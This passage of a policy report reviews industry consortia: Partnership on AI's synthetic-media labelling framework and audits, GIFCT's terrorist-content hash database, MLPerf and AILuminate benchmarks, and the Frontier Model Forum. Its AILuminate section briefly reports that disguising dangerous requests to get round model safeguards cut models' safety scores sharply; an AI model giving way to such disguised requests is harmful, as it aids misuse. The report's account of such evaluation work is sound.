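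The Partnership wants workers to help decide what companies disclose, and suggests union bargaining as a model because unions can request information from an employer during negotiations. Such bargaining would be harder to arrange for many data workers. In Egypt, for example, most of them find tasks through global platforms and count as independent providers, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026).

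Companies could already answer many of the outstanding questions by completing the Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024). The template covers what share of workers come through suppliers and platforms, where they live, who pays for their equipment, whether they can appeal against a suspension and what help they get after seeing traumatic content. No member appears to have published a completed version.

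Some workers are obtaining the records themselves. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) shows that moderators in Africa can use European data protection law to request their employment documents if their employer transfers their personal data to Europe. If people who had worked on DeepMind's projects obtained their pay records this way, they could compare them with the local living wage to check whether the company kept its promise.

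## Labels on AI-generated images and video

Since 2019 the Partnership on AI has advised companies to tell people when images, video or audio have been made or substantially altered with AI. This advice is easier to test than most of the Partnership's guidance, because anyone can post an AI-generated picture on social media and see whether a label appears. When journalists tried this in October 2025, the platforms labelled only a third of the journalists' posts. Most platforms did better in March 2026, but it is unclear how much the Partnership contributed to the improvement.

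### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In May 2019 the Partnership, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS held a workshop in London on AI-generated disinformation. *Protecting Public Discourse from AI-Generated Mis/Disinformation* (Leibowicz, Ellis and Gregory, 2019) describes two possible defences that news organisations and technology companies discussed there. One was detection, in which software examines a video for traces of forgery. The other was provenance, a record of where a file came from and how people have changed it.

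The Partnership started with detection. Facebook was organising the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition to build software to recognise deepfakes (realistic fake videos of people). The Partnership formed a steering committee on AI and media integrity, and XPRIZE, one of its members, wrote that the committee's first project would be to oversee the contest. WITNESS's *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs* lists Facebook and Microsoft among the committee's first members, so the companies behind the contest also helped to oversee it.

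The DeepFake Detection Challenge attracted 2,114 teams, according to *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021), a survey. The organisers tested the entries on 10,000 videos that the teams had not seen. The results in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) imply that about 40% of entries did worse than a program that gave every video a 50% chance of being fake. The Verge reported that the winning entry was right about 65% of the time on difficult real-world examples.

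Some participants later had doubts about detection. Claire Leibowicz, who led the Partnership's work on synthetic media, interviewed 13 people from organisations involved in it and ten government policymakers. One media participant quoted in Leibowicz (2025), *Regulating Reality*, concluded that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors", because forgers can learn to evade them. Another was surprised at how little the detectors had improved since the contest.

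### Where C2PA came from

Provenance, the record of a file's history, attracted more lasting support. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the best-known technical standard for recording it. The Partnership on AI claims on its anniversary timeline that its members envisioned C2PA at a 2019 Partnership meeting and that their conversations inspired its creation.

C2PA announced its founding in February 2021 with six members: Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that verifies photographs (C2PA, 2021). It brought together two projects that it dates to 2019. Adobe had founded the Content Authenticity Initiative with The New York Times and Twitter, and the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and The New York Times had founded Project Origin. C2PA does not mention the Partnership in its account.

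Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who chaired the Partnership's board, gave a third account, which Microsoft (2021) published on the day C2PA launched. He sketched a technical solution soon after the World Economic Forum in early 2019 and developed it with colleagues at Microsoft. The team found willing partners at the BBC. It had also met people at CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times through a working group at the Partnership, and learned that they were already thinking about provenance.

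The Partnership therefore seems to have helped some of the founders meet, but not to have given them the idea. All four founders of Project Origin attended the London workshop, where participants suggested standardising ways to confirm provenance. Adobe is not on the list of participants, although its partners Twitter and The New York Times are. Horvitz chaired the Partnership, so he had good reason to give it more credit if he thought it deserved more.

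The introductions were still useful, because a provenance standard does little good until many companies agree to use it. Adobe and Microsoft had each started work on the problem, so C2PA might have formed without the introductions. But the Partnership may have made it easier for the two companies to agree on one standard instead of promoting two.

### How a label reaches the viewer

Most automatic labels depend on four steps.

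1. An AI image generator makes a picture and adds a signal that software can read.
2. Someone uploads the file to a social media platform.
3. The platform checks the file for the signal.
4. The platform shows a label to users.

The signal can be metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. Under the C2PA standard, the metadata includes a digital fingerprint of the file, which the generator signs with a secret key. If someone later alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches and software can detect the change. However, someone can still delete the metadata, and taking a screenshot creates a new file without it.

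Another kind of signal is a watermark, an invisible pattern in the picture itself, such as Google's SynthID. It is harder to lose by accident, but the platform needs the right software to find it.

Platforms can also ask users to declare that they used AI, or run software that estimates whether an image or video is AI-generated. Neither method is reliable against people who want to deceive, because they can lie or choose a generator that adds no identifying signal.

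### What the framework's supporters agreed to do

In February 2023 the Partnership on AI launched *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a framework for AI toolmakers, creators and platforms that it had drafted over a year with more than 50 organisations. It asks companies that build AI tools to make their "best efforts" to add hidden signals. It asks creators to disclose artificial elements, especially when viewers would otherwise misunderstand what they see. Platforms should disclose AI-generated posts from users when they "confidently detect" them.

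The recommendation covers only content that platforms "confidently" detect as AI-generated. A platform that never checks for C2PA metadata will rarely detect anything with confidence, so it can leave most AI-generated posts unlabelled and still follow the recommendation. Under the framework, platforms should also look for harmful synthetic media, but that doesn't cover the many AI-generated posts that are harmless.

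Organisations that formally supported the framework agreed to join a "community of practice", where they would discuss problems, and to attend one or two meetings in 2023. They also agreed to supply every year a case example of how they had explored the framework in their own work. The Partnership said it would not audit or certify anyone, and compared the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws.

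The Partnership used the case examples as a substitute for enforcement. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), two of its staff, conceded in *From Principles to Practices* that companies often promote voluntary rules to avoid regulation, but wrote that the Partnership could at least insist that supporters describe publicly what they had done.

| Date | Supporters that supplied a case |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Adobe, BBC, Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok, WITNESS |
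| November 2024 | Meta, Microsoft, Stanford HAI, Thorn, Truepic |
| By June 2025 | Code for Africa, Google, Meedan |

Each of the 18 supporters supplied the Partnership with only one case. Meedan notes that the ten organisations in the first row had backed the framework since its launch. Under the original terms, each of those ten would have owed three cases by February 2026.

The Partnership on AI itself ended the collection of cases. Its *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* called the cases from Google, Meedan and Code for Africa the "final round" and said the exercise was nearing its end in its current format. Leibowicz and Cardona had already written that the cases took enormous effort from staff and supporters. The decision is understandable, but it meant that a duty to report every year produced only one report.

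### What the case studies found

Many of the cases describe difficult decisions. The BBC used AI to replace people's faces in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, and told viewers so in the narration and captions. CBC considered a similar technique to protect a news source but decided against it, partly because its audience was not yet familiar with synthetic media. Both broadcasters could reasonably say they had followed the framework.

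In May 2024 Meta began marking posts "Made with AI". The label also appeared on real photographs retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026). A photographer who had removed a stray object from a picture could seem to have faked the whole scene. Photographers complained, and on 1 July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was more accurate for edited photographs but less informative about entirely artificial pictures.

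The Partnership on AI (2024) published the case that November and described the change as a response to user feedback. Photographers' complaints are enough to explain the change. There is no sign that the framework prompted it, but the case helped other companies see the problem. The Partnership then recommended a better definition of which uses of AI are important enough to disclose.

Google's research identified two ways that labels can backfire. People who see labels on some AI-generated pictures may assume that any unlabeled picture is real. Dishonest people can also dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, because people know that convincing fakes exist. Google concluded that besides being told whether something is AI-generated, viewers need information such as its source and age.

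Weeks before South Africa's 2024 election, a political party released an unlabeled AI-generated video of the national flag burning. The video outraged voters, and the president called it treasonous. In its case study of the video, Code for Africa, a non-profit that works on digital democracy, argued for full disclosure of AI-generated content. In another, researchers at Stanford HAI found that labels have only a limited effect on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, because the images are harmful even when everyone knows they are artificial.

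In June 2025 the Partnership collected its advice from the cases in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025). The paper recommended showing where all media came from, including authentic photographs, and using consistent symbols across platforms. It also suggested that organisations consider outside verification for high-stakes uses.

The cases cannot show how often companies labelled AI-generated content, because supporters chose their own subjects and could describe either a general policy or one difficult decision. Several of Leibowicz's interviewees doubted that voluntary promises achieve much. One from industry, who had worked on such promises, called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind", while others valued them as a first step towards laws. The critics were blunt even though Leibowicz works for the Partnership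 and knew many of the interviewees.

### What happened when outsiders tested the labels

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, carried out its first audit in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%.

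Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only AI-generated videos made with its own tool, even though Rijo reports that it had introduced automatic labels based on C2PA metadata in May 2024. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings. Leibowicz told Indicator that the results proved the need for "rigorous verification", which the Partnership had declined to provide when it launched the framework.

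In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 | Did the owner support the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Yes (Microsoft) |
| Pinterest | 67% | No |
| YouTube | About half | Yes (Google) |
| TikTok | About a third | Yes |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Yes (Meta) |

Pinterest was the only platform whose owner did not support the framework, yet it came first in October and tied for first in March. One company is too small a sample to prove that the framework made no difference, but supporters did not do better as a group.

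Many of the failures happened because companies used different signals. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a simpler metadata tag that some companies use instead of C2PA or alongside it. IPTC also worked out which platforms could read which generators' files.

| | OpenAI's files | Google's files | Meta's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal in the file | C2PA metadata | C2PA metadata in a more complex form | IPTC tag only |
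| LinkedIn | Labelled | Labelled | Not labelled |
| Pinterest | Labelled | Not labelled | Labelled |
| Instagram | Seems not to read C2PA | Seems not to read C2PA | Labelled some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised files from two of the three companies, which fits their score of 67%. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but it did not seem to add C2PA metadata to pictures from its own AI website. IPTC recommends that every generator include both signals. That would be a fairly simple fix, so the remaining problem seems to be mainly priorities and coordination.

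Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA metadata but sometimes use it only internally, without showing users a label. One possible reason, according to a media participant in Leibowicz's study, is that companies that control a screen are jealous of "every square inch" of it. A label takes up some of that space and may make a post less appealing.

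Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram had improved since October, but the scores from the two audits are not directly comparable because the audits used different test files. For example, a platform that recognises files from Google and OpenAI but not from Meta would score 67% if a third of the test files came from Meta, and 50% if half of them did. Results also depended on the device Indicator used to upload a file.

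Some of the improvement was probably real. Google was adding C2PA metadata more consistently in March. TikTok labelled no videos from other companies' tools in October, but in March it labelled about a third of a set that came entirely from such tools. A different mix of files cannot easily explain that change.

### Laws that require labels

Governments have begun to require the labelling that the framework only recommended. According to Rijo, China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated images, audio and video since September 2025, and India issued labelling rules in February 2026. The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026.

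California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, after legislators delayed it by seven months. It requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free tool for checking whether a file came from their system. Large online platforms and device makers will have duties in 2027 and 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). State authorities can seek significant civil penalties from companies that break the law, but individuals cannot sue under it.

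These laws can't explain Meta's change of wording in July 2024, which followed the photographers' complaints. They may have contributed to the improvement between October 2025 and March 2026. The European and Californian rules had not yet taken effect, but companies knew about them and may have been preparing. Bad publicity from the first audit and ordinary technical progress on C2PA could also have contributed. The framework is a less likely cause, since it had been in place for more than two years when the platforms did badly in October 2025.

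The law is a more convincing explanation for what happened in the summer of 2026. Google added a panel called "How this ad was made" to its advertising menus on 9 July, 24 days before the European rules took effect. Some AI companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Several of the largest developers had already promised the White House in 2023 to work on watermarking. According to Satish M's *AI Labels Everywhere* (2026), YouTube also began automatically labelling some realistic AI-generated videos in 2026 when the uploader had not disclosed the use of AI, though its reasons are less clear.

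Some companies have not obeyed the new laws either. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for detection tools from 13 companies that make or host AI generators. Seven appeared to have no public tool. Of the other six, only one had a tool that correctly identified every image from its own generator.

Indicator had not published a third audit of platform labels by September 2026. The following month, Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, flagged 3,379 advertising files on Facebook and Instagram as containing AI-generated material and found that only two disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). This count is hard to interpret because the company benefits if undisclosed AI looks common, and its software may have flagged some genuine pictures. It is also not comparable with Indicator's audits of the platforms, because advertisers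 decide what to disclose. Indicator could estimate the effect of a legal duty much better by repeating its March test, with the same mix of files, before and after California's platform rules begin.

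## Two consortia that ran shared technical systems

The Partnership on AI mainly gives advice, so outsiders struggle to find out whether companies follow it. Two other consortia from the same period ran technical systems that their members shared. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) manages a database that helps online platforms find terrorist material, and MLPerf compares how fast computer systems handle machine learning. Outsiders can fairly easily see which companies take part. But GIFCT publishes very little to show whether its database leads companies to remove the right posts, and companies can stay out of MLPerf when they expect a poor result.

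### What GIFCT's founders promised

In the joint statement that Microsoft published in June 2017, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised to:

- improve the database of terrorist material they already shared;
- exchange best practices as they developed machine learning tools to detect and classify such material;
- define standard methods for reporting how much terrorist content they removed;
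- commission research on countering extremist messages and on decisions about removal;
- help smaller companies develop the technology and procedures they needed;
- share knowledge with governments, civil society groups and academics.

They set no dates or targets. The database predates GIFCT, so the consortium can take credit for expanding it but not for the idea.

GIFCT has kept its promise to commission research. It funds an academic network at King's College London and spent about $392,000 on it in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). The promise on machine learning is harder to check. In 2022 GIFCT invited outside researchers to build tools for classifying and translating content, and in 2025 it ran a working group on AI. That year's three working groups had 178 participants from 40 countries, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). These activities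 don't show how much the founders told one another about their own detection software.

The promise of standard reporting seems to have led to a much weaker requirement. Members must publish regular transparency reports, but GIFCT asks only for the number of takedowns "in general", so a company can belong to GIFCT without disclosing how much terrorist material it removed.

### How companies share a hash

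A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, such as a picture, video or document. Some hashes change completely if anyone alters the file. Others stay similar when two pictures look alike, so software can recognise a copy that someone has cropped or compressed. Companies can exchange hashes without sharing the original material or any information about the user who posted it.

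GIFCT describes the process in roughly four steps.

1. Company A finds a terrorist video on its platform, calculates a hash, labels it and adds it to the database.
2. Someone uploads a copy of the video to company B's platform.
3. Company B's software calculates a hash for the upload and finds the match.
4. Company B's staff review the upload and decide whether it breaks their own rules.

GIFCT lets members decide how to use the hashes, because their rules and services differ, so a match does not automatically remove anything. This protects users to some extent, since one company cannot order another to delete a post, but it also lets companies ignore matches. The Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* criticised GIFCT for this, quoting a case study which said that companies "are not even required to take action". Companies also do not have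 to report matches to anyone.

GIFCT originally accepted only material from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, it began accepting attackers' footage of their own violence. It later added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda.

### Members, conditions and the board

A platform that wants to join GIFCT must meet six conditions:

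- publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity;
- let users report posts and appeal against decisions;
- be willing to explore technical ways of countering such activity;
- publish regular transparency reports;
- publicly commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights;
- support civil society groups that challenge extremism.

These conditions have changed what some companies do. While working with GIFCT's advisers in 2025, six platforms made a public commitment to human rights and three published their first transparency report. GIFCT probably deserves more credit for these changes than a body that only publishes advice would, because companies had to take these steps to join. However, European law also requires many platforms to publish transparency reports, so some companies may have had to write them anyway.

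The conditions also drove some companies away. In 2021, 14 companies had access to the database, including five that had never joined GIFCT. When GIFCT took over management of the database from Meta, it told these five they could keep their access if they started applying for membership. According to GIFCT (2022), all five lost access.

Membership has grown quickly since then, while the database has grown more slowly.

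| | Members | Hashes | Distinct images, videos and texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 22 | 2.1 million | 370,000 |
| End of 2024 | 33 | 2.3 million | 408,000 |
| End of 2025 | 39 | 2.4 million | 408,000 |

The last column better reflects how much material the database covers, because one video can have many hashes. The number of hashes rose by about 123,500 in 2025, but the number of distinct items hardly changed. Members may mostly have added new versions of material already in the database, or new items may have replaced ones that members deleted. The figures for earlier years are slightly inconsistent. In its report on 2023, GIFCT (2025) counted about 390,000 distinct items, but in its report on 2024, GIFCT (2025) described the total of 408,000 as an increase of 38,000, which implies a starting point of 370,000.

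The membership figures count platforms, so they overstate how many separate companies take part. Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were three of the 22 members in 2022. The seven platforms that joined in 2025 included TikTok, Snap, Roblox and Anthropic. None of the seven appears on GIFCT's list of members that use the database or are preparing to.

X, formerly Twitter, is the only founder to have left. The Sunday Times reported in 2024 that GIFCT's members thought X's place on the board undermined the group's credibility and were worried about material on the platform from the Palestinian militant group Hamas, according to Khaleej Times. GIFCT's report on 2024 no longer listed X as a board member but still listed it as a database user. X ended its membership in 2025. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its own trust and safety work, and it did not mention the dispute. Embarrassment over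 the reported criticism could plausibly have contributed to X's departure, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The remaining founders still control GIFCT. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on the board, and the other members elect up to two more companies each year. GIFCT (2025) presented the election of Discord and Twitch for 2026 as a response to advice to widen the board. The founders can still outvote them by three to two. Civil society groups and governments sit on a separate committee, which GIFCT's *Governance* describes as guiding the board, but the committee has no vote on the board's decisions.

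### What the reports show about mistakes

If one company wrongly adds a news report about an attack to a shared database, every other company that checks the database may flag copies of it. The risk is greatest where the label calls for judgement. About three quarters of the behavioural labels are for material that glorifies terrorism, which is harder to define than a video of a killing.

GIFCT cannot check the hashes itself because it does not hold the original files, so it relies on members to report entries they disagree with. By late 2022, members had given a second opinion on 34,014 hashes, or 1.63% of the total, and judged that 6% of these did not meet the criteria. GIFCT also expressed the disputed hashes as 0.097% of the whole database, but this is not an error rate because more than 98% of the entries had no second opinion. The 6% is not a reliable error rate either, because members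 did not choose the hashes at random and GIFCT says that such disagreements often reflect differences between companies' rules. Three years later, only about 2% of hashes had feedback.

GIFCT organised a more systematic check in 2022, asking several members to review random samples of the hashes they had added. The companies reported no significant errors, although they corrected some labels and removed a very small number of hashes. GIFCT did not publish the size of the samples or the number of mistakes, and the companies were checking their own entries. They had already deleted the original files for some hashes, so nobody could check whether those entries were correct. GIFCT generally keeps such hashes so that platforms can still recognise the material if it is uploaded again.

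In one clear mistake that year, two hashes matched a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit. The company that had added them removed them after feedback from another member. The correction is a good sign, but it depended on another company noticing and reporting the problem.

GIFCT's reports give the number of hashes but omit the most important figures, which are how many posts matched the hashes, how many of those posts companies removed, and how many they restored after an appeal. A human rights assessment in 2021 recommended that GIFCT work with outsiders to develop measures of how members use the database. GIFCT listed the idea for "further consideration" in 2022, but its report on 2025 still contains no such measures.

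Outside evaluations have not filled this gap. Researchers from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, led a review of the database in 2024. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, they worked with GIFCT on recommendations to improve accuracy and transparency, which GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025. GIFCT's next annual report again gave no error rate.

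The New York attorney general's office and the British regulator Ofcom examined how platforms responded to a racist shooting in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022. According to GIFCT, both found its members' joint efforts notable and suggested improvements. Members shared hashes for 870 visually distinct items during that response. This shows that they cooperated while people were spreading altered copies of the attacker's material, but not how many people saw the material or how many copies the companies stopped.

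### Complaints from human rights groups

Human rights groups worry that companies will remove too much content. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* warns that wrongful enforcement is more likely to affect groups such as Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages. Companies may also delete evidence, such as a video that could help document a crime. Smaller platforms have fewer staff to review matches, so the safeguard in the fourth step may be weakest at the companies that depend most on the database.

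GIFCT's main reply is that members make their own decisions and must let users appeal. This is a reasonable defence of GIFCT itself, but if several companies remove a user's post because of the same bad hash, the user still has to appeal to each company separately. Even a successful appeal may not correct the database, because members decide whether to remove the hashes they added.

In 2021, GIFCT acknowledged that many people consulted for the human rights assessment thought the database focused too heavily on Islamist material and neglected white supremacist material. It responded by expanding the criteria and adding labels for different ideologies. In 2022, 97% of the hashes with an ideology label were for Islamist extremism, but only 0.05% of all hashes had such a label, so the figure is weak evidence about the database as a whole. GIFCT attributed the imbalance to its original reliance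 on the UN list.

The expansion to manifestos and propaganda documents has added little so far. The database contained about 200 distinct texts in 2022 and about the same number at the end of 2025. Attackers' own footage has added more, with the far-right attacks in Christchurch, Buffalo and the German city of Halle accounting for about 169,000 hashes, or 7% of the total.

GIFCT adopted a human rights policy in 2022 and has since trained members to apply such principles in their work. Business for Social Responsibility, the non-profit that did the assessment, praised GIFCT for publishing it in full and responding to each recommendation. This praise is not fully independent, because GIFCT had paid for the assessment and continued to work with the organisation. Funding may also limit what GIFCT can do about accuracy. In 2025, it spent about $216,000 on the database and its response to attacks,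 less than 7% of its total expenses of $3.2 million.

### How MLPerf compares computer systems

MLPerf had a simpler aim than GIFCT. Its founders wanted a fair way to compare how fast different systems train AI models, and later added tests of how fast systems run trained models. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium formed in 2020, now manages the tests.

In each round, the organisers choose tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, and set a target quality for each one. In the first round, one task was to train a particular image-recognition model until it classified 74.9% of test images correctly. The score was the time a system took to reach that target. This prevents companies from scoring well merely by processing images faster. Less precise calculations can speed up processing, but the model might then learn less from each image and take longer to reach the target.

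Companies can enter two divisions. In the closed division, everyone uses essentially the same model and training method, so differences in speed come mainly from the hardware and the software that runs it. The open division allows a different model, which lets companies experiment more but makes the results harder to compare. Training times vary by chance, so companies repeat each test several times.

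Companies run the tests themselves and submit their results with the code and records. Before publication, the participants examine one another's submissions and can object if they think someone has broken the rules. As competitors, they have the expertise and the motive to find violations. MLCommons then publishes the accepted results on the same day, along with the code, so other engineers can try to reproduce them.

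Three companies, Google, Intel and Nvidia, submitted results to the first training round, published in December 2018. In the training round of June 2025, MLCommons published 201 results from 20 organisations. That September, 27 organisations took part in the tests of running trained models. Many of the newer participants make servers or rent out computing power, so they can use the results to show that their systems get the best performance from another company's chips.

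All these companies had commercial reasons to take part. Customers spend heavily on AI hardware and want performance claims that rivals have checked. Good results are also advertising, and Nvidia has promoted its own since the first round. Engineers can learn from the code that competitors publish. A company that takes part in MLPerf therefore benefits directly, whereas a platform that reviews another company's hashes for GIFCT mostly helps others.

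MLPerf has largely achieved its goal, because its published results provide the comparison its founders wanted. But companies choose which tests to enter and can withdraw a result before publication. AMD supported the project at its launch in 2018 but did not submit training results for its own AI chips until 2025. Before then, buyers could not use MLPerf to compare how fast AMD's and Nvidia's chips trained models. AMD may have lacked competitive hardware or preferred to have its engineers work on other things.

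### AILuminate and the risk of a bad grade

In December 2024 MLCommons used its experience with speed tests to launch AILuminate, which grades how safely AI models respond to dangerous requests. A low grade is more embarrassing than a slow result on a speed test, because it suggests that a product might harm people.

The first version covered 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide, hate and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons prepared 24,000 prompts and kept half secret so that developers could not train their models on them. It then used other AI models to check whether each response broke the benchmark's rules.

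The grade depends mostly on a comparison with reference models. If those models gave unacceptable responses to 2% of the prompts, the grades would work as follows.

| Grade | Unacceptable responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 6% |

A "good" model is therefore about as safe as the reference models, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. The first version also tested only single written prompts, so it could not show how a model would behave in a long conversation or when carrying out tasks on a computer.

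MLCommons published grades for models from several leading developers. Two of Anthropic's Claude models received "very good", as did smaller models from Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model received "good". No model received "excellent". The lowest grade, "poor", went only to a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

MLCommons made the test harder in October 2025 by disguising dangerous requests in ways people use to get round a model's safeguards. The safety scores of the 39 text models it tested fell by an average of about 20 percentage points. Both results together are more useful to a customer than the original grade alone, because people who want to misuse a model don't always ask directly.

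A developer can release a model despite a low grade, and it does not have to fix the model's weaknesses or test the next version. Developers have since replaced the models that MLCommons graded at the launch, so those grades are of little use for judging the products people used in 2026.

The large developers still appeared in the results after MLCommons began to measure safety. But this is weaker evidence that they were willing to be measured than a submission to MLPerf, because MLCommons can test a publicly downloadable model without its developer's help. GIFCT's growth is also weak evidence of such willingness, since GIFCT does not publish the error rates of individual members. The departures from GIFCT suggest that companies may leave when membership brings new duties or unwelcome attention. A stronger test would be for GIFCT to publish each member's wrongful removals, or for MLCommons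 to grade every major new model whether or not its developer agreed.

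## The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It focuses on severe dangers, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The Forum has published a lot of technical advice, and since 2025 its members have had a private channel for warning one another about such dangers. Outsiders cannot tell how much the advice or the channel has changed what the companies do.

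### The promises of July 2023

In their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), the founders said they aimed to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and support the use of AI against society's biggest problems. They also promised an advisory board and invited other developers to join. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report and the dated list in its *Publications* show what followed.

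| Promise | What followed by July 2026 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | No announcement of one | Apparently not |
| Best practices | 18 short briefs, starting in October 2023, and five longer technical reports, starting in April 2025 | Yes |
| Safety research | A research fund, which began its first round of grants in April 2024 | Yes |
| Secure ways to share information among companies, governments and others | An agreement in March 2025 that covers only members | Partly |
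| Work with governments and civil society | A US government consortium in February 2024, five written comments to US agencies and testimony to Congress in June 2026 | Mostly with the US government |
| AI for society's biggest problems | One brief on using AI for cyber defence, in November 2024 | Barely |
| Admit other developers | Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 | Yes |

The promise of an advisory board was the easiest to test, because the founders said what they would do and roughly when. Confino (2023) reported on launch day that the Forum would set up the board "over the coming months". Three years later, there is no sign of it. Outside biosafety experts attend the Forum's biology working group every two months, but they advise on technical questions, not the Forum's strategy.

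The Forum has also dropped its aim of addressing society's biggest problems. The *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three core mandates, and that aim is not one of them. Narrowing the work was probably sensible for such a small organisation. It hired its executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023 and its first other employee in March 2024, according to a tax filing that Siviq reproduces.

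### How it differs from the Partnership on AI

Non-profits cannot join the Forum, although they hold half the board seats at the Partnership on AI. The Forum's six directors all work for member companies, four of them in policy or public affairs. According to *Our mission*, the Forum has the tax status of a business association, is funded by its members' fees and does not lobby. Like the Partnership, it does advise officials. One of Confino's interviewees warned at the launch that policymakers would have to make sure such advice did not lead to lax rules "virtually co-written" by the industry.

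The Forum is also much smaller than the Partnership. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, while the Partnership took in $9 million in 2024. If the six members paid equal shares, $3 million would come to $500,000 each.

Companies must meet stricter conditions to join the Forum than to join the Partnership. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must:

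- show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- publicly acknowledge the risks and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them;
- show that it reviews the safety of its models and that a review may delay or stop a release;
- support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders;
- take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

These conditions could limit adverse selection, since a company with no safety record should not get in. But a company can meet the third without ever having delayed a model, and the Forum describes no inspections after a company joins and no procedure for expelling it. The second condition has the most obvious public result, but the same six companies promised governments in May 2024 that they would publish such guidelines, so that result cannot be credited to the Forum alone.

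### Who belongs and who does not

Only Amazon and Meta have joined the Forum since its launch. In May 2026 it still had six members, all American. All but Anthropic also belong to the Partnership on AI. xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not members of the Forum.

The Forum counts a model as a frontier model if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer several months behind the leaders could still qualify. Lack of ability therefore probably does not explain every absence from the Forum. Some companies may have failed the safety conditions, and others may never have applied.

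These absences matter because a flaw in members' models may also affect other companies' models. They also limit how far the Forum can solve the collective action problem, because members still compete with companies outside it.

Other parts of the industry have organised separately. In July 2026 more than 30 companies joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a security group led by the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*).

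### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders and philanthropic donors set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for independent research. The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The annual report does not list Amazon or Meta among the supporters.

The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The average grant rose from about $330,000 to at least $470,000. The Forum says the fund has allocated more than $10 million so far, which leaves less than $2 million unallocated.

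Two of the funded projects produced tests for dangerous biological knowledge.

- SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, about practical problems in virus research. A model that answers them well could help a legitimate scientist, but also someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test.
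- Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts that test whether a model would help someone at different stages of an attack with bacteria. At the end of 2025 the prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would itself be dangerous.

Such tests are useful because a developer that writes its own test may make it too easy, even unintentionally. But the Forum does not report which companies have used such tests, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release.

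The fund has also become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund's management, so a body that AI developers pay for and control now manages grants for research into the risks of their products.

### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about severe risks. The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

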